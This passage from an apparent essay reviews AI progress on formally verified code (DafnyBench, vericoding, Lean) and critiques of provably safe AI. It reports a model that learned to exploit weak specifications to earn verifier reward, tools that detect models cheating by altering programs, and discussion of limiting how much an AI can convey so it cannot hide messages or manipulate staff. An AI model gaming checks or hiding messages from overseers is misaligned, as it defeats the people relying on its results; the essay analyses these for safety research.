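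For the real programs, they used a larger version of the DafnyBench collection, with 1,326 programs instead of 782. They set aside 1,000 for training and 326 for testing. Of those 326, only 83 failed to verify without annotations, so the test used those 83. These are the success rates after different kinds of training:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 6.0% |
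| 250 real programs | 15.7% | 20.5% |
| 500 real programs | 20.5% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 real programs | 15.7% | 39.8% |
| DafnySynth | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 real programs and DafnySynth | 50.6% | 39.8% |

Llama solved 42 of the 83 programs, up from 13, which raised its score from 15.7% to 50.6%. The gain is too large to be due to chance, although with so few programs the margin of error on the final score is about ten percentage points either way. Every training run had the same number of steps, so the gain came from the extra data, not from longer training.

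Llama's large gain came from combining the synthetic and real programs, though the blog post attributes it to the synthetic dataset. DafnySynth alone took Llama only to 27.7%, and the real programs alone gave it little or no benefit. CodeLlama, by contrast, improved steadily with more real programs, and adding DafnySynth to all 1,000 did not help. The evidence that cheap synthetic data helps is promising but inconsistent, and it comes from only two models and one small test.

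GPT-4o is also much stronger than the two models that learned from its programs. The experiment shows that a small model can learn from a larger one's output, but not that the strongest models could improve in the same way. The training and test programs came from the same collection, so similar exercises may have appeared in both.

Llama's 50.6% is not comparable to the 56% calculated above for Claude 3 Opus, because the programs were different and dafny-annotator determined where to insert Llama's annotations.

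Poesia and colleagues write that annotations are often not the main difficulty in producing verified software. Their tool needs a finished program with a correct specification. Many of the test programs also contain lemmas, which are smaller results that a person has already stated and proved for use in the main proof. A developer starting a new program would have to write the lemmas too.

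## 2025 and 2026: higher scores and the case for provably safe AI

In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues tested newer models with the 782 DafnyBench programs and the prompts that Loughridge's team had used in 2024. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, verified 89.2% of the programs, compared with 67.8% for Claude 3 Opus in 2024. On the programs that Dafny cannot verify without annotations, the score rose from about 56% to about 85%.

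In his November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark cited a larger increase, from 68% to 96% in one year. The 68% is one model's score, whereas the 96% is the share of programs that at least one of seven models solved. Pooling results raises the score even if no model improves. For example, two models that each solve 80% of the programs, and fail independently of each other, solve 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% between them. For single models, the increase is from 68% to 89%, which is still large because the best model now fails on about a third as many programs.

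Two later systems added tools around a model. In January 2026 Banerjee and colleagues reached 86.2% with DafnyPro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than Opus 4.1. DafnyPro strips the annotations from each answer and rejects it unless the remaining code is identical to the original, so a model can't pass by changing the program. In June 2026 *AxDafny*, by Breen, Letson and colleagues, reported 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system allows up to 20 attempts, keeps notes on lessons from earlier ones, and uses a second model to look for cheating. Its score is 3.5 points higher than Opus 4.1's, but the paper treats DafnyPro as the previous best and so reports a gain of 6.5 points.

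| Date | Model and method | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| September 2025 | Seven models pooled | 96.8% |
| January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 86.2% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | 92.7% |

Small differences between the top scores mean little. Because 70 of the original test files did not compile, a model that only added annotations could score at most about 91%. Any higher score on the original files includes some repairs.

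### Could the models have memorised the answers?

DafnyBench's test programs have been public for years, with their annotations, and Dafny code is rare. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of training models on Dafny, reports that only about 1,200 samples from across the internet remained after cleaning. A model trained on public Dafny code has therefore probably seen much of DafnyBench.

However, a model that had memorized the annotations should succeed on its first try. Breen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5% of the programs on the first try and GPT-5.5 only 54.6%. The rest of the gain came from repeated attempts with feedback from the verifier, mostly within the first five rounds.

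Bursuc and colleagues provide another check on the role of memory. They made 443 tasks from DafnyBench in which the model has to write the program as well as the proof. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.0% of these and 66.6% of 677 tasks based on Python exercises that the team had newly translated into Dafny. If memory mattered a great deal, the model should have scored higher on the older DafnyBench programs, although the two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Memory probably explains some of the rise in scores since 2024, but nobody has measured how much.

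### Writing both the program and the proof

Vericoding is harder than the DafnyBench task, because the model receives only a specification and has to write both the program and its proof. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages and gave nine models up to five attempts at most of the tasks they tested. These are the main results, leaving out a large set of Lean tasks with weaker specifications:

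| Language | Best single model | Nine models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Tegmark gave the pooled figures in his talk. The low score for Lean may be partly due to the method, since a person writing Lean constantly sees the state of the proof, while the models saw it only five times.

The Lean result soon became outdated. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) retested 423 of the Lean specifications. The newest closed American models did about as well as their predecessors under the original procedure and without extended reasoning. Yao then let the models work as agents that could search Lean's mathematical library and respond to errors over many turns. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks with up to 50 model calls per task.

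Yao also tried tree search, the idea behind VerMCTS, a project Loughridge worked on in 2024. One version solved more medium-difficulty problems at a lower cost, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones.

The optimism behind DafnyBench rested on an analogy with theorem proving in mathematics, which has since advanced much further. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025, as Tan recounts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million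 lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But mathematicians already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states and lacked only a proof, whereas a software developer usually has to work out the right statement to prove as well.

### From test scores to safe AI

Tegmark presents the verification results as progress towards provably safe AI. That conclusion depends on four premises:

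- AI makes proofs cheap.
- Developers can turn what a neural network has learned into code.
- People can specify what "safe" means.
- A proof about a mathematical model of the world holds in the world itself.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors, but Loughridge is not. Each approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI's outputs against the specification before they take effect. The AI can remain a neural network, so this version does not always depend on extracting code.

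### Are proofs becoming cheap?

Most of Loughridge's papers are relevant to this premise, and the later results strongly support it for small programs. However, the vericoding tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, while real software consists of many parts that depend on one another.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 larger projects, averaging 63 specifications each. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The unproved specifications in a project often depended on the same few missing invariants, so the agent could not finish them one at a time.

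Production code may be even harder. Tegmark said in his talk that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying the messaging app Signal. Tan built a Lean benchmark from the verification of a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and describes the preliminary results on it as weak.

One reply is that developers can design new software to be easy to verify. In five cases, the agents that Ye and colleagues tested replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one and then proved all 250 specifications, up from 201 with the original algorithms. The simpler programs were less efficient, though. Breen and colleagues saw the same problem in solutions to programming contests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, only 32 passed the contest's tests. The other 43 took too long or used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Their specifications did not limit running time or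 memory.

These limits may not last, given how quickly the Lean score rose. If proofs become easy to produce, software will become more secure even if the other three premises are false. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes this case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that an AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas verified software could remove the bugs that attackers need. Securing power grids and water supplies in this way would limit the damage that a hostile AI could do.

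But secure software is different from safe AI behaviour. A verified login system can guarantee that nobody enters without valid credentials, but it can't stop an AI from talking an employee into giving up a password or from misusing access that its owner gave it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing library for Python, makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He favours using AI to build verified software but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

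### Can developers extract what a network has learned?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving properties of a network directly is hopeless, because even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Tegmark's plan avoids this problem by deploying verified code in place of the network, which requires a way to translate the network's knowledge into code.

MIPS, the 2024 project on which Loughridge was a middle author, is direct evidence that this can work, but only for very small networks and simple algorithms. Tegmark conjectures that it could also work for more powerful systems, because the fraction of knowledge that can be expressed as code grows with intelligence. Cats can't write code at all, and people can express a modest fraction of what they know in a language such as Python. If the trend continues, an AI close to superintelligence could export much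 of its knowledge as verified programs.

The vericoding results fit this conjecture but hardly test it, because they show only that models can write code for tasks that already have a precise specification. Much of what makes neural networks valuable may be knowledge that people cannot write down as rules, such as how they recognise faces. Hatfield-Dodds expects that ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, companies would still want to deploy neural networks for those tasks, and their risks would remain.

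Tegmark replies that people can separate discovering a method from carrying it out. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket, nobody would put Bengio at the controls. Engineers would ask him to write the method as code and would then verify it. This argument is convincing for rocket guidance, which engineers already do with explicit equations, but less so for jobs like running a company, where new situations often require judgement.

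Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that society could limit itself to AI tools that do not act on their own. Someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 answer to this problem is hardware that runs code only if it comes with a proof of compliance. That hardware would have to be adopted worldwide, and better proof-writing does not help achieve that.

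### Can people specify what "safe" means?

None of Loughridge's papers tests this premise. DafnyBench takes its specifications as given, but specifications can be faulty even for small programs. Bursuc and colleagues later inspected a sample of successful vericoding answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

Training can make weak specifications a bigger problem. Tan trained a model on Dafny tasks by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its answer. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit gaps in the specifications without solving the intended problems. The verifier did not flag this because every proof it accepted was valid. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's errors, training raised the pass rate from 9.7%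 to 31.1%.

Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradict each other, which exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But the researchers acknowledge that no automatic check can establish that a specification captures what people intended.

Safety in the world is much harder to define than the correct output of a sorting program. Ammann replies that the approach does not need a complete account of human values. For an electrical grid, people would only need to specify the conditions it must never enter, and AI could help them find gaps in the specification by suggesting surprising cases that it allows. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

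This reply narrows the premise, which makes it more plausible but leaves out some of the most worrying dangers. The approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would write a specification that rules out exploiting human psychology.

Ammann proposes containing such systems, partly by restricting what the AI can communicate. If a task has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is, it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. With 1,023 acceptable answers and the option to decline, its choice could convey log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, enough to begin hiding a message. The mathematics is sound, but few valuable tasks have a single correct answer. The same commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would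 qualify, and Ammann's post gives no estimate.

### Does a proof about a model hold in the world?

Loughridge's papers do not address this premise either, since their proofs concern only what a program computes. Critics of guaranteed safety, quoted in Ammann's post, point to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. They say engineers used formal methods to check that its software would run correctly, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail.

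Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model. Her main reply is that the model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution, a property called sound overapproximation. For example, if a machine becomes dangerous at 60 degrees, a model that shows only that the temperature will stay below 50 is enough to prove the machine safe.

Keeping such bounds narrow enough to be useful is difficult. If the model could prove only that the temperature will stay below 80, the bound would be correct but would not establish safety. Simple methods for calculating bounds can lose precision quickly. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated can conclude only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Better methods track how quantities are related but require more computation. Another commenter calls it "risible" to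 claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible for the problems that matter.

Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring a safety proof for every DNA synthesis job, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that scientists could rule out infection without simulating an entire human body. They would check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of caution.

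That is a real simplification, though Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current technology. A proof that a virus can't enter human cells also wouldn't cover a sequence that produces a toxin or destroys crops. Someone would have to identify each danger and model it separately.

Ammann also suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller if the observations depart from the model. The commenter who dismissed the bounds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. However, Ammann does not promise complete certainty. One of her examples is a proof that the chance of a dangerous temperature is at most 1%, and monitoring protects against errors in the model behind that figure. This makes her approach similar to ordinary safety engineering. She also claims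 less than Tegmark and Omohundro did in their 2023 proposal, in which the laws of physics would make the harm impossible.
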